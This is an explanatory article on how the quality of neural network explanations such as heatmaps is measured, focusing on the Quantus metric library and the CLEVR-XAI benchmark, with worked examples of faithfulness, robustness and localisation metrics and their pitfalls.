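# Measuring the Quality of Neural Network Explanations: Quantus and CLEVR-XAI

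## Why explanations need testing, and what can be tested

A neural network uses numerical weights, often millions of them, to turn an input, such as a photograph, into an output, such as the label "horse". It acquires these weights in training. Anyone with access to the network can inspect the weights, but doing so does not reveal why a particular photograph got its label. Explanation methods are meant to provide the reason. The most studied kind assigns each feature of the input (for an image, each pixel) a number, called its relevance, for its importance to one output of the model. A heatmap is a picture that colours each pixel by its relevance.

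Dembinsky, Lucieri and colleagues (2025) point out in *Unifying VXAI*, a review of the field, that different methods can give conflicting explanations of the same output. Two tools from overlapping research groups in Berlin help people work out which explanations to believe. Quantus is a software library containing more than 30 metrics, which are procedures for scoring the quality of an explanation (Hedström, Weber and colleagues, 2023, *Quantus*). CLEVR-XAI is a set of computer-generated images and questions for which the relevant objects are known in advance (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020, *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*).

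### The horse and the copyright tag

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, compared two image classifiers on PASCAL VOC 2007, a benchmark of 9,963 photographs with objects from 20 classes. One was a neural network. The other was a Fisher vector classifier, an older kind of model that summarises small patches of the image statistically and passes the summary to a linear classifier. Over all classes the network was clearly better, but on horses the two were about level: 81.60% average precision for the network, 80.45% for the Fisher vector model. (Average precision measures how reliably a classifier ranks photographs with a horse above photographs without one.)

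Lapuschkin and colleagues then made heatmaps for both models. The network's relevance was on the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector model's was mostly on a copyright tag in the bottom left corner of the picture. About a fifth of the horse photographs had such a tag, and apparently nobody had noticed in the years researchers had been using the benchmark. When the team cut the tag out, the Fisher vector model no longer recognised the horse, but the network's output hardly changed. They also pasted the tag onto a picture of a sports car in a meadow, and the Fisher vector model labelled the car a horse.

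The "Clever Hans" of the paper's title was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping out answers with its hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse was reading cues in the questioner's posture. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) retells the story as a warning about newer explanations of language models.

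In both cases, an intervention settled whether the explanation was right. The heatmap with its relevance in the corner was right about the model even though it looked broken, whereas one with its relevance on the animal would have looked much better and been wrong. The first heatmap was credible because it implied that cutting out the tag would lower the score, a prediction that could have failed but held. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that interpretability methods in general should produce claims like this, which are falsifiable, reproducible and predictive.

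Viewers can also miss what a correct heatmap shows. The neural network in the same study also used a shortcut. It recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make each photograph square, which was mostly plain blue around aeroplanes. Lapuschkin and colleagues missed this when they inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by eye. They found it only after an algorithm had sorted the heatmaps into clusters.

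### Six ways to compute relevance

The heatmaps of the horses came from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), one of six methods discussed below. In the notation of Arras and colleagues, $f_c(x)$ is the model's score for class $c$ on image $x$, and $x_i$ is the value of pixel $i$ (strictly, of one of its colour channels).

- The gradient, $\partial f_c / \partial x_i$, is the rate at which the score changes when pixel $i$ changes slightly and the others stay put.
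- Gradient times input multiplies that rate by the pixel's own value, $x_i$.
- Integrated gradients needs a second image for comparison, whose pixels hold a baseline value such as black or the mean colour. The method moves from that image to the real one in small steps, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the difference between the pixel's real value and its baseline value.
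- LRP starts from the output score and passes it backwards through the network, layer by layer. In the basic rule, each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that feed it in proportion to what each contributed, so the total stays the same down to the pixels.
- Guided backpropagation computes a gradient but throws away negative values on the way back, at every unit of the ReLU type (a unit that passes on positive numbers and outputs zero otherwise).
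- Grad-CAM works on the last convolutional layer, a stack of coarse grids that record where in the image certain patterns occur. It weights each grid by its average gradient, adds the grids up, keeps the positive part and enlarges the result to the size of the image.

Even a simple, fully known model can lack a single correct list of feature importances, because explanation methods measure different quantities. Take $f(x) = 3x_1 + x_2$ at the point $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 6$, where the output is 9. The gradient is (3, 1), so the first feature matters more. Gradient times input and the basic LRP rule both give (3, 6), so the second matters more. Integrated gradients also gives (3, 6) with baseline values of (0, 0), but it gives (3, 1) with baseline values of (0, 5). None of these results is an error. The gradient measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while the other methods divide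 the output, or its difference from the baseline output, among the features.

### Looking right and being right

With a real network, most people would judge by eye and pick the method whose heatmaps trace the object well. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) showed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* how misleading this can be. They compared heatmaps with the output of an edge detector, a simple algorithm that marks sharp changes in brightness and has no access to any model, and found that some of the heatmaps looked strikingly similar to it.

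They then replaced a trained image classifier's weights with random ones, from the top layer down, which destroys whatever the network has learned. In this randomisation test, an explanation that depends on what the model learned should change. The gradient and Grad-CAM heatmaps changed, but the guided backpropagation heatmap stayed practically the same, however much of the network was random.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input fell in between. In their heatmaps of a bird photograph, the bird's outline was still visible after the team had randomised several blocks of layers. But the signs of the relevances were scrambled, and the rank correlation between the old and new signed values dropped to about zero almost at once. Both methods multiply by the input, so the photograph remains visible in the heatmap whatever the model does, and the bird a viewer sees there may come from the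 photograph alone.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, insist on distinguishing two qualities that are easy to confuse when viewing explanations this way. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. An explanation can have either without the other. The heatmap on the copyright tag, for example, was faithful but at first sight implausible. A plausible but unfaithful explanation is more dangerous. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and takes the explanation to be the model's real grounds. If the explanation is plausible, the judge has no reason to doubt it, even when it is unfaithful.

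### No answer key

People test a classifier by showing it photographs they have already labelled and counting its correct answers. Explanations usually have no such labels to be checked against. Hedström and colleagues add that there is no universally accepted definition of a correct explanation, or even of the properties one should have. The toy model above lacks only an agreed definition, but real networks have both problems, since nobody knows how they actually reached their answers.

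Annotators can't judge whether an explanation is faithful to the model. Jacovi and Goldberg observe that a person who could do so would already understand the model and not need the explanation.

Dembinsky and colleagues explain why a single heatmap is ambiguous when the correct explanation is unknown. If the relevance falls on the horse, the model may be using the horse, in which case the explanation is faithful, or it may be using the tag in the corner, in which case the explanation method has failed. If the relevance falls on the corner, either the model or the explanation is at fault. A user who judges by how the heatmap looks will sometimes lose trust in a sound model and sometimes, which is worse, gain trust in a flawed one.

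### Three ways to evaluate an explanation

One approach is to score properties that a good explanation should have, instead of comparing it with a correct answer. Quantus does this with metrics in six categories. The best-known example is pixel-flipping, which removes pixels in order of relevance and records how the model's score changes. Cutting out the copyright tag was a manual, one-step version of this test. Such tests are automatic and can run on the same model and data that someone intends to use, and a bad result can be evidence against an explanation.

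A good result is harder to interpret, because every such test assumes something about how models work. Jacovi and Goldberg trace the tests in the literature to three assumptions:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way.
- On similar inputs, a model makes similar decisions if and only if its reasoning is similar.
- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent.

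Robustness tests rely on the second assumption. They check that an explanation stays the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not. Pixel-flipping relies on the third assumption, which fails easily. If a photograph contains both a tag and a show-jumping hurdle, and either is enough for the label "horse", removing the tag may change nothing even though the model was using it. Arras and colleagues also worry that the model's output during pixel-flipping may be unreliable, because a photograph with holes in it is unlike anything in its training data.

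Jacovi and Goldberg also object that explanation methods are too easy to refute. Any explanation simplifies the model, so a determined critic will always find an input where the two differ. They would rather measure degrees of faithfulness, with some idea of how much is enough for a given use. Researchers have since produced many graded scores but agree little on what is enough. Dembinsky and colleagues sorted the metrics from 362 publications into 41 groups, 18 of them specifically for faithfulness, and found that few metrics come with a threshold for a good explanation. Metrics can also give conflicting results. As of November 2026, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls faithfulness an open validation problem, because the available tests rely on different assumptions and their conclusions vary across tasks and models.

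The second approach is to build the missing answer key. An easy way is to take ordinary photographs, have people outline the objects, and check how much relevance falls inside the outlines. This tests localisation, but on the horse photographs the faithful heatmap of the Fisher vector model would score terribly, while an unfaithful one that highlighted the animal would score well. Objects in photographs also tend to be in the middle, so, as Arras and colleagues note, always picking the centre of the image does respectably on one popular version of the test. Jacovi and Goldberg would keep human-provided answers out of faithfulness tests altogether, because such answers describe what the model should have done.

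CLEVR-XAI tries to rescue the idea by controlling the task. The background of its images is a uniform grey plane that carries no information, and each question determines which objects are needed for the answer. Samek told BIFOLD, a Berlin research institute, that "we know exactly what the model has to look at". This is a much stronger basis for testing than outlines on photographs. But a model may not have used what it has to use, so one must still argue that a model with a high rate of correct answers is unlikely to have reached them another way. The result also covers explanation methods on only one kind of model and one artificial task, so it doesn't show whether the ranking carries over to, say, chest X-rays.

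The third approach is to ask people. If they only rate how good an explanation looks, the result measures plausibility, and Dembinsky and colleagues cite evidence that ratings of the same explanation vary with the task and the rater's cultural background. Measuring how well people perform with the help of an explanation seems more objective, but it can also mislead. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the nicer-looking explanations, and their decisions would improve, although the highlighted words had nothing to do with the model's reasoning.

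A better experiment, which Jacovi and Goldberg credit to Doshi-Velez and Kim, is to show people the input and the explanation and ask them to predict the model's output. This at least compares the explanation with the model's behaviour. But a model can reach a predictable output in an unexpected way, so correct predictions do not establish that the explanation is faithful either. No automatic score can replace studies with people for finding out whether an explanation helps anyone, and Dembinsky and colleagues call such studies the gold standard for that purpose.

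### Who built the tools

Quantus came out of the Understandable Machine Intelligence lab at TU Berlin. Marina Höhne began leading the lab in February 2020 with funding from the federal research ministry, according to *intelligent machines also need control* from the Berlin Institute for the Foundations of Learning and Data (BIFOLD). In November 2022 Höhne became head of a data science department at the Leibniz Institute for Agricultural Engineering and Bioeconomy (ATB) in Potsdam and a professor at the University of Potsdam, the science news service idw reported. ATB's staff page *Prof. Dr. Marina Höhne*, stored in January 2026, still lists Höhne at ATB and as a member of BIFOLD. The 2023 Quantus paper lists TU Berlin as an affiliation for its first author, Anna Hedström. ATB's *Doktorand Anna Hedström* also lists Hedström as a doctoral researcher, with publications up to 2024.

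Researchers at the Fraunhofer Heinrich Hertz Institute, an applied research institute in Berlin, helped develop both tools. Leila Arras, Ahmed Osman and Wojciech Samek all worked there when they presented CLEVR-XAI in 2020. Samek and Sebastian Lapuschkin, also of the institute, are co-authors of the Quantus paper, where Samek also lists affiliations with TU Berlin and BIFOLD. Hedström, Lapuschkin, Samek and Höhne published together again in 2025.

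These researchers also have a stake in one of the methods being tested. LRP came from a project of Samek and Klaus-Robert Müller, and when it ranked among the best methods on CLEVR-XAI, Samek told BIFOLD that the team was "extremely happy". The images and the benchmarking code are public, so anyone who suspects that the comparison favors LRP can rerun it.

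## Scoring explanations with Quantus

Quantus runs in Python and works with neural networks built in PyTorch or TensorFlow, two common programming toolkits. To score explanations, a user supplies the model and its heatmaps, chooses metrics and sets their parameters. The parameters need the most care, because adjusting one can change which explanation scores best.

### Supplying the model and the heatmaps

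The user passes in a trained model, a batch of inputs, and a label and a heatmap for each input. The label determines which of the model's outputs the metric tracks, so it has to be the class that the heatmap explains. The heatmaps can come from any software, including the explanation methods built into Quantus.

Localisation metrics also need a mask that marks the relevant region of each image. Robustness metrics also need the explanation method itself, because they compare the original heatmap with new heatmaps of slightly altered copies of the image.

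To compare several methods, the user lists the methods and metrics, and one command computes every combination and averages the scores over the images. Each parameter setting counts as a separate metric. The documentation's example lists max-sensitivity (a robustness metric) twice, with 10 and 20 random samples. This makes it easy to see whether a parameter affects the scores.

### Choosing among six categories

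Hedström and colleagues sort the metrics into six categories:

| Category | Question | Better score | Metrics in the 2023 paper | Metrics in version 0.6.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | Do the features with the most relevance affect the output most? | High | 9 | 12 |
| Robustness | Does the explanation stay the same when the input changes slightly and the output does not? | Low | 4 | 8 |
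| Localisation | Does the relevance fall inside a region marked in advance? | High | 6 | 7 |
| Complexity | Does the explanation rest on only a few features? | Low | 3 | 3 |
| Randomisation | Does the explanation change with random weights, or for another class? | High | 2 | 4 |
| Axiomatic | Does the explanation obey a stated mathematical rule? | High | 3 | 3 |

Quantus had 27 metrics in 2023. Hedström and colleagues counted two each in Captum and AIX360 and one in TorchRay, three other explanation libraries. Quantus now has 37, including the two localisation metrics that Arras and colleagues devised for CLEVR-XAI.

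Hedström and colleagues released Quantus 0.6.0 on 21 July 2025, and it was still the latest version in October 2026. It handles images, time series and tables. According to the release notes in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of quantus*, it also has initial support for Hugging Face language models, but only those that classify text.

Some metrics are exceptions to the directions in the table. A higher score is better for sparseness, although it belongs to the complexity category, and a lower score is better for pixel-flipping, although it measures faithfulness. Averaging the raw scores within a category would therefore combine metrics where higher is better with metrics where lower is better.

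A metric can also favour one kind of explanation. Completeness, an axiomatic metric, checks whether the relevances add up to the difference between the model's output and its output at the baseline values. In the earlier toy model, integrated gradients with baseline values of zero gives (3, 6), which adds up to the output of 9 and passes. The gradient gives (3, 1), which fails because it adds up to only 4, but the gradient isn't designed to divide up the output.

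The library's developers warn that the metrics' inventors have not verified these implementations. They add that a metric may not measure the quality it is named after. For instance, entropy is only one possible interpretation of "complexity".

### Three metrics in detail

*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (Hedström, Bommer and colleagues, 2023), a paper on testing explanation metrics, gives formulas for the three metrics that matter most here.

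Pixel-flipping produces a curve of the model's score as baseline values replace the pixels, most relevant first. If $s_k$ is the score at point $k$ of the curve and $p_k$ is the share of pixels replaced by then, the result is the area under the curve:

$$\text{area} = \sum_{k=1}^{n} (p_{k+1} - p_k)\,\frac{s_k + s_{k+1}}{2}$$

Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and ends at 0.1 once every pixel is replaced. If it drops to 0.3 by the halfway point, the area is 0.40. If it is still 0.8 there, the area is 0.65, and the explanation is worse. Flipping one pixel at a time is usually too slow for photographs, so users flip them in groups.

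Faithfulness correlation also takes account of how large the relevances are. It picks random sets of features $S$, replaces each set with baseline values $\bar{x}_S$, and correlates the set's total relevance with the drop in the score:

$$\Psi_{FC} = \underset{S}{\operatorname{corr}}\left(\sum_{i \in S} \Phi_i(x),\; f(x) - f\left(x_{[x_S = \bar{x}_S]}\right)\right)$$

Here $\Phi_i(x)$ is the relevance of feature $i$. The best possible value is 1.

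Max-sensitivity measures robustness. It adds small random changes $\delta$ to the input, computes a new heatmap each time, and keeps the largest difference from the original heatmap:

$$\Psi_{MS} = \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \frac{\|\Phi(x) - \Phi(x+\delta)\|}{\|x\|}$$

Lower scores are better. Because the score is a maximum, drawing more samples can only raise it, so scores from different numbers of samples aren't comparable. Quantus draws 200 samples by default. Multiplying every relevance by ten also makes the score ten times higher, although the heatmap looks the same, so users usually rescale heatmaps before comparing methods.

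### How the baseline value can decide the winner

Consider a model with two pixels, $f = 2a - b$, where $a = 0.5$, $b = 0.1$ and the output is 0.9. Explanation A ranks $a$ first and explanation B ranks $b$ first. Pixel-flipping replaces each explanation's top pixel and checks how far the output falls:

| Baseline value | Output after replacing $a$ (explanation A) | Output after replacing $b$ (explanation B) | Winner |
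|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | −0.1 | 1.0 | A |
| White (1) | 1.9 | 0.0 | B |

Both rows use the same model and explanations. Replacing a pixel gives it another value rather than removing it, and the test measures the effect of that particular change. The value of $a$ raises the output compared with black and lowers it compared with white. Replacing $a$ with mid-grey (0.5) would have no effect, because $a$ already has that value.

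Integrated gradients can produce both explanations. For this model, it gives explanation A, with relevances of (1.0, −0.1), if its own baseline is black, and explanation B, with relevances of (−1.0, 0.9), if its baseline is white. Each explanation therefore scores better than the other on the test that shares its baseline. Changing the test's baseline can also reverse the faithfulness correlation. If this metric replaces one pixel at a time, explanation A scores 1 when the replacement is black and −1 when it is white.

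Signs cause a similar problem. Many users take the absolute value of every relevance before scoring, which turns (−1.0, 0.9) into (1.0, 0.9) and ranks $a$ first. Explanation B would then lose the advantage it had in the white test. Quantus' *Getting Started* warns that this choice and the way users rescale heatmaps can significantly affect the results. Practice still varies. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), for example, uses Quantus to test a new explanation method and keeps the signs for every metric except max-sensitivity.

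*For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (Møller, Ibragimov and Igel, 2026) measured how much the baseline value matters on a real network. It used deletion curves, which work like pixel-flipping, and insertion curves, which start from a fully altered image and restore the most relevant pixels first. The score is the area under the insertion curve minus the area under the deletion curve, so higher is better.

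They compared three explanation methods on ConvNeXt, a convolutional network (one that processes an image with small filters). RISE covers the image with many random masks and gives each pixel credit for the model's score when that pixel stays visible. Ra-NEM is their own method, a second network that they trained to produce heatmaps with good insertion and deletion curves. The third was integrated gradients. The last column comes from their main experiment on the same network, in which deleted pixels became zero and the insertion curve started from a blurred image:

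| Method | Noise | Zero | Blur | Zero for deletion, blur for insertion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ra-NEM | 0.429 | 0.466 | 0.261 | 0.468 |
| RISE | 0.266 | 0.267 | 0.198 | 0.253 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.138 | 0.191 | 0.160 | 0.332 |

Møller and colleagues conclude from the first three columns that the baseline value changes the scores but apparently not the ranking. In the last column, however, integrated gradients overtakes RISE. If the two experiments were otherwise alike, mixing two common baseline values caused second and third place to swap. Ra-NEM ranked first with every baseline choice, but Møller and colleagues had trained it on this kind of score with all three replacements, so its lead is weaker evidence that its heatmaps are faithful more generally.

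### Images unlike the training data

Arras and colleagues worry that the score may fall because a photograph with holes in it is strange, rather than because the holes hid something important. Even a well-chosen baseline value does not remove this worry. Scattered holes may disrupt a network more than one solid patch of the same area, in which case the test would reward heatmaps for being scattered.

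ROAR (Remove and Retrain), which Sara Hooker and colleagues published in 2019, deals with this by training networks on altered images. For each explanation method, the tester replaces the pixels the method rates most relevant in all the training and test images, then trains a new network on the altered training images and measures its accuracy on the altered test images. The more the accuracy falls, the better the method was at finding useful pixels.

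Retraining takes a lot of computation. Comparing ten explanation methods at five levels of removal requires fifty training runs, and more if each is repeated to average out chance. A more basic objection is that retraining produces a different network from the one that needed explaining. Suppose a heatmap correctly shows that a classifier recognises horses by a copyright tag. ROAR would delete the tag from every training photograph, and the new classifier would learn to recognise the animals instead. Its accuracy would hardly fall, so the correct heatmap would get a bad score.

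ROAD (Remove and Debias), published by Rong, Leemann and colleagues in 2022, keeps the original network and tries to make the altered images less strange. It fills each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. Quantus includes this test and records the model's accuracy over a whole test set as more pixels are removed.

ROAD takes much less computation because it needs no retraining, but it measures accuracy over a whole test set, so it evaluates an explanation method in general and cannot show whether a particular heatmap is trustworthy. The neighbours of a removed pixel also often reveal roughly what was there, so the removal is incomplete. Filling a large gap by averaging produces a smooth patch, which may still be unlike the images the network was trained on.

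### A heatmap that never changes

Robustness metrics don't use a baseline value, but they can give a high score to an uninformative explanation. A heatmap that is identical for every image explains nothing, yet it gets a max-sensitivity of 0, the best possible score.

The metric can also give a faithful explanation a poor score. For example, a model might output the larger of two features, $f = \max(a, b)$, with $a = 0.50$ and $b = 0.49$. The output depends only on $a$, so the gradient is (1, 0). If $a$ falls to 0.49 and $b$ rises to 0.50, the output is still 0.50, but it now depends only on $b$, so the gradient becomes (0, 1). The gradient correctly reflects this change, but by the formula above its max-sensitivity is at least 2.0, while a constant heatmap of (0.5, 0.5) scores 0.

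Quantus' *User guidelines* acknowledge the underlying problem, which is that robustness metrics require similar explanations for inputs that look similar to people, regardless of how the model represents them. Some newer metrics in the library divide the change in the explanation by the change in the model's internal representation. This is fairer to the faithful gradient if the representation changed too, but the constant heatmap still gets a perfect score.

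Defenders of robustness metrics usually argue that nobody should read them alone. Hedström and colleagues say that no metric suits every task and recommend judging explanations on several criteria together. A constant heatmap, for example, would fail the randomisation test because it cannot change when the model's weights do. On this view, robustness helps in choosing between two explanations that already score well on faithfulness.

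Recent users of the library mostly agree that explanations should be scored with several metrics. *NObSP* (2026) reports several because each favours some kinds of explanation method over others. *No Single Metric Tells the Whole Story* (2026) argues that faithfulness should not be the only criterion, because its metrics can be statistically unreliable. Using several metrics is a sound defence, but it works only if another metric in the set can detect what robustness metrics miss.

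### Thirteen methods on eight networks

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, August 2026) used Quantus 0.6 to score 13 explanation methods on eight image classifiers. One classifier was ResNet-50, a convolutional network. The other seven were vision transformers or hybrids, which cut an image into patches and use a mechanism called attention to combine information from different patches. Two of the 13 methods work only on the standard vision transformer, ViT-B/16.

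The team ran every network on the same 1,000 photographs from ImageNet-S, a dataset with exact outlines of the objects. They took absolute values of all relevances and rescaled each heatmap to run from 0 to 1. To keep the computation manageable, they used 3 samples for max-sensitivity instead of the default 200, and 20 random sets of 224 features for faithfulness correlation instead of 100 sets.

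**Localisation.** The experiments mainly tested whether methods that do well on a convolutional network also do well on transformers, and often they did not. In the Pointing Game, a method scores a hit if its single most relevant pixel falls inside a box around the object. Grad-CAM scored a hit in 98% of images on ResNet-50 but only 55% on EfficientViT-B2, a transformer with a form of attention that needs less computation. Picking a pixel at random would score 61%. The rank correlation of the methods' results between pairs of networks averaged 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings.

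The high scores were also less impressive than they looked. Grad-CAM scored 100% on the transformer Swin-B, but Nishankar and colleagues found that 51% of its relevance fell inside the object's exact outline. No method they tested this way exceeded 60% on any network.

**Robustness.** Grad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM that weights the grids differently, had an average max-sensitivity of 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.2 on ViT-B/16. A few extreme images caused most of the difference. In a second run on 100 images, the ViT average was 18.1, but the median, which better represents a typical heatmap, was only 2.0. One image scored 523.

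Attention rollout was the most stable method, at 0.09. It multiplies attention weights across the layers of ViT-B/16 to trace where information came from. People use this method in practice, yet its heatmaps were nearly flat, close to the constant heatmap in the objection. It scored 64% in the Pointing Game, barely better than chance.

Faithfulness correlation was almost useless for telling the methods apart. All the averages lay between −0.072 and 0.085, and the scores for individual images had a standard deviation of about 0.23. Correlating 20 pairs of unrelated numbers gives the same spread, so a single image's score was little better than chance. Averages over 1,000 images should be much more precise, but a statistical test found no consistent ranking of the methods across the eight networks (p = 0.57).

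The settings may partly explain the result. A set of 224 features is less than half a percent of the image, so replacing it may hardly affect the output. Taking absolute values also gives positive relevance to pixels that lower the score, which conflicts with the metric's assumption that replacing pixels with positive relevance makes the score drop. Nishankar and colleagues limit their conclusion to the configuration they tested and leave testing other settings to future work.

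They also used the faithfulness estimate, a related metric that correlates relevances with drops in the model's predicted probability. On ViT-B/16, attention rollout scored lowest of the 13 methods (−0.120) and RISE scored highest (0.089), although RISE's heatmaps were even flatter. The defence of robustness depends on distinctions like this one, but across all the networks the differences on this metric narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055).

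A well-designed fake heatmap would have passed the remaining criteria. One that put the same small bright spot in the centre of every photograph would get a perfect max-sensitivity score and a very high sparseness score. It would also do well in the Pointing Game, since Nishankar and colleagues found that any compact, centred heatmap hits the box in nearly every image. A randomisation test would have detected the fake, but the comparison did not include one.

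## Scoring explanations against known answers with CLEVR-XAI

In CLEVR-XAI, the procedure that generates each question also identifies the objects needed to answer it. The relevant region changes with each question, so the fake heatmap with a bright spot in the centre would do badly.

### Building the answer key

Arras and colleagues started from CLEVR, a set of images and questions that Johnson and colleagues published in 2017 to diagnose how well models reason about pictures. Its generator places simple 3D objects on a grey plane and records the position, colour, size, material and shape of each. Arras and colleagues rendered 10,000 new scenes with 3 to 10 objects. They rendered every scene again with the lights off and each object in its own flat colour to show which pixels belonged to each object.

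Each question comes with a small program that computes its answer from the record of the scene. For "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?", the program narrows the scene to the tiny objects, then the cyan ones, then the spheres. It checks that exactly one object is left and looks up its material. The pixels of that object form the ground-truth mask. CLEVR-XAI has 39,761 simple questions like this, each with a single target object. The target covers 2.6% of the image on average.

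Another 100,000 questions are more complex and involve counting, comparisons and spatial relations. Several objects can matter to the answer, and there is no single correct way to decide which, so Arras and colleagues made several masks. One example question is, in effect, whether anything else is the same size as the shiny sphere. The program for this question selects the shiny objects, finds the one sphere among them, collects the other objects of its size and checks whether there are any.

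| Mask | Objects in the example | Average number of objects |
|---|---|---|
| Unique | The small brown sphere | 2.0 |
| Unique first-non-empty | Also the other small objects: a grey cube, a purple cylinder and a cyan cube | 2.5 |
| Union | Also the large purple cylinder, which the program selected at first because it is shiny | 4.8 |
| All objects | Everything in the scene | 6.5 |

The second mask is named after the first non-empty set of objects found when going backwards through the program. Even this mask may include too much, because a model could correctly answer "yes" after finding one small cube, without using the other two small objects.

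### Why a question tests more than a label

Images in ordinary classification tasks usually contain one object. Arras and colleagues point out that a classifier detects all the important features of an image regardless of class, and combines them into class scores only in its last layer. Heatmaps for different classes can therefore look much alike, so a heatmap that highlights the object is weak evidence that the explanation method has explained a particular output.

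In CLEVR-XAI, the same image can be paired with different questions, and the relevance should move to another object when the question changes. An edge detector would mark every object in the scene, so it would score poorly against a mask that contains only one. The objects are placed at random, often close together or partly hidden, so a heatmap that only highlights the center would usually miss the target. Unlike removal tests, the benchmark does not alter the images or the model.

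### Two metrics

Relevance mass accuracy is the share of the total relevance that falls inside the mask:

$$\text{mass accuracy} = \frac{R_{\text{within}}}{R_{\text{total}}}$$

Relevance rank accuracy ignores the size of the relevances and uses only their order. If the mask $GT$ has $K$ pixels, the metric takes the $K$ most relevant pixels in the image and counts how many are in the mask:

$$\text{rank accuracy} = \frac{|P_{\text{top }K} \cap GT|}{|GT|}$$

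A few extreme pixels can sharply lower mass accuracy without changing rank accuracy. Suppose a 16-pixel image has a mask of four pixels with relevances of 6, 3, 1 and 0. Outside the mask, one pixel has 5, another has 2 and the rest have zero. The mask holds 10 of the 17 units of relevance, so mass accuracy is 10/17, or 0.59. Two of the four highest values (6, 5, 3 and 2) are in the mask, so rank accuracy is 2/4, or 0.5. If the 5 becomes 50, mass accuracy falls to 10/62, or 0.16, but rank accuracy stays at 0.5.

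Mass accuracy doesn't require the relevance to fill the whole object. It gives a perfect score to a heatmap whose only relevant pixel is inside the mask. Arras and colleagues say the same of rank accuracy, but it reaches 1 only if every pixel of the object ranks above every pixel outside it. A faithful heatmap for a model that recognises metal from one bright reflection would have a mediocre rank accuracy.

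Most explanation methods give each pixel three relevance values, one per colour channel, and some are negative. Both metrics need one non-negative number per pixel. Arras and colleagues tried ten ways of combining the three values and kept the best for each method. For mass accuracy, the best combinations squared the values, which gives strong peaks more weight. Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, object that squaring removes the sign, so evidence against an answer counts the same as evidence for it.

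### The scores

Arras and colleagues trained the model, a Relation Network, on the original CLEVR images. Four convolutional layers process the image, and a separate component processes the question. The network then compares every pair of positions in the image, taking the question into account, adds up the results and selects one of 28 answers. It answered 98.2% of the simple questions and 93.3% of the complex ones correctly.

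The scores are averages over the simple questions that the network answered correctly. The last column counts relevance on any object in the scene, to check that the method at least avoids the background.

| Method | Mass accuracy, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Mass accuracy, all objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.90 |
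| Integrated gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Gradient times input | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

SmoothGrad averages the gradient over noisy copies of the image. Excitation backpropagation is the same as LRP with one particular rule in every layer, so Arras and colleagues count ten methods although they report eleven sets of scores. Samek counted eleven methods when speaking to BIFOLD.

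LRP scored highest on both metrics for the target object. Integrated gradients put slightly more of its relevance on objects in general than LRP did, but about a quarter of its total fell on objects the question wasn't about. Guided backpropagation also did better than the gradient, although randomising the network's weights hardly changes its explanations.

Some of these differences come from the grey background. Integrated gradients gives little relevance to pixels close to their baseline value, whatever the network does. Its best baseline here was the mean colour of the training images, which is also grey. With a black baseline, its mass and rank accuracy were both only 0.27. Gradient times input was hurt by the background, because the pixel values ran from 0 to 1 and the grey plane therefore counted as a substantial input. Arras and colleagues expect that this method would have done better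 if they had shifted the values to average zero.

Grad-CAM's last place is probably partly due to the network. Arras and colleagues blame the method's averaging of the gradient over all positions, which dilutes information about where the evidence was. But the layer sizes they give also imply that the last convolutional grids have only 7 × 7 cells. Each cell covers about 330 pixels of the image, while the average small object covers 189. The convolutional layers also never receive the question, so the grids are the same for every question about a scene. Grad-CAM can change only how much weight each grid gets, which makes it hard to single out one object.

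Arras and colleagues excluded complex questions that involve counting, where the network made more mistakes, and those whose correct answer is that no such object exists. On the remaining complex questions, LRP's mass accuracy was 0.82 with the narrowest mask and 0.91 with the union mask, compared with 0.67 and 0.87 for integrated gradients. The choice of mask therefore affects the size of LRP's lead, but the order of the methods stayed largely the same.

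### Did the network use the target object?

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish two meanings of "ground truth". The first covers the features that determine the correct label in the data, and the second covers the features that influenced the model's output, even if the model relied on a spurious cue. The CLEVR-XAI masks record the first, but a faithful explanation has to match the second.

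In one of Arras and colleagues' examples, the network was asked for the colour of a yellow rubber ball and answered "brown". All eleven heatmaps got a mass accuracy of 0.0. Arras and colleagues think that the network had based its answer on a small brown cylinder instead. If so, heatmaps that highlighted the cylinder correctly showed what the network had used, and the mask did not. For this reason, Arras and colleagues scored only the questions that the network answered correctly.

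A network can still answer correctly by luck. There are only two materials, so a network that used the wrong object would give the right material about half the time. Lucky answers to questions about material should therefore be about as common as wrong ones. The network got only 1.8% of the simple questions wrong, so it probably did not often rely on the wrong object alone. But it may have used other parts of the scene as well as the right object.

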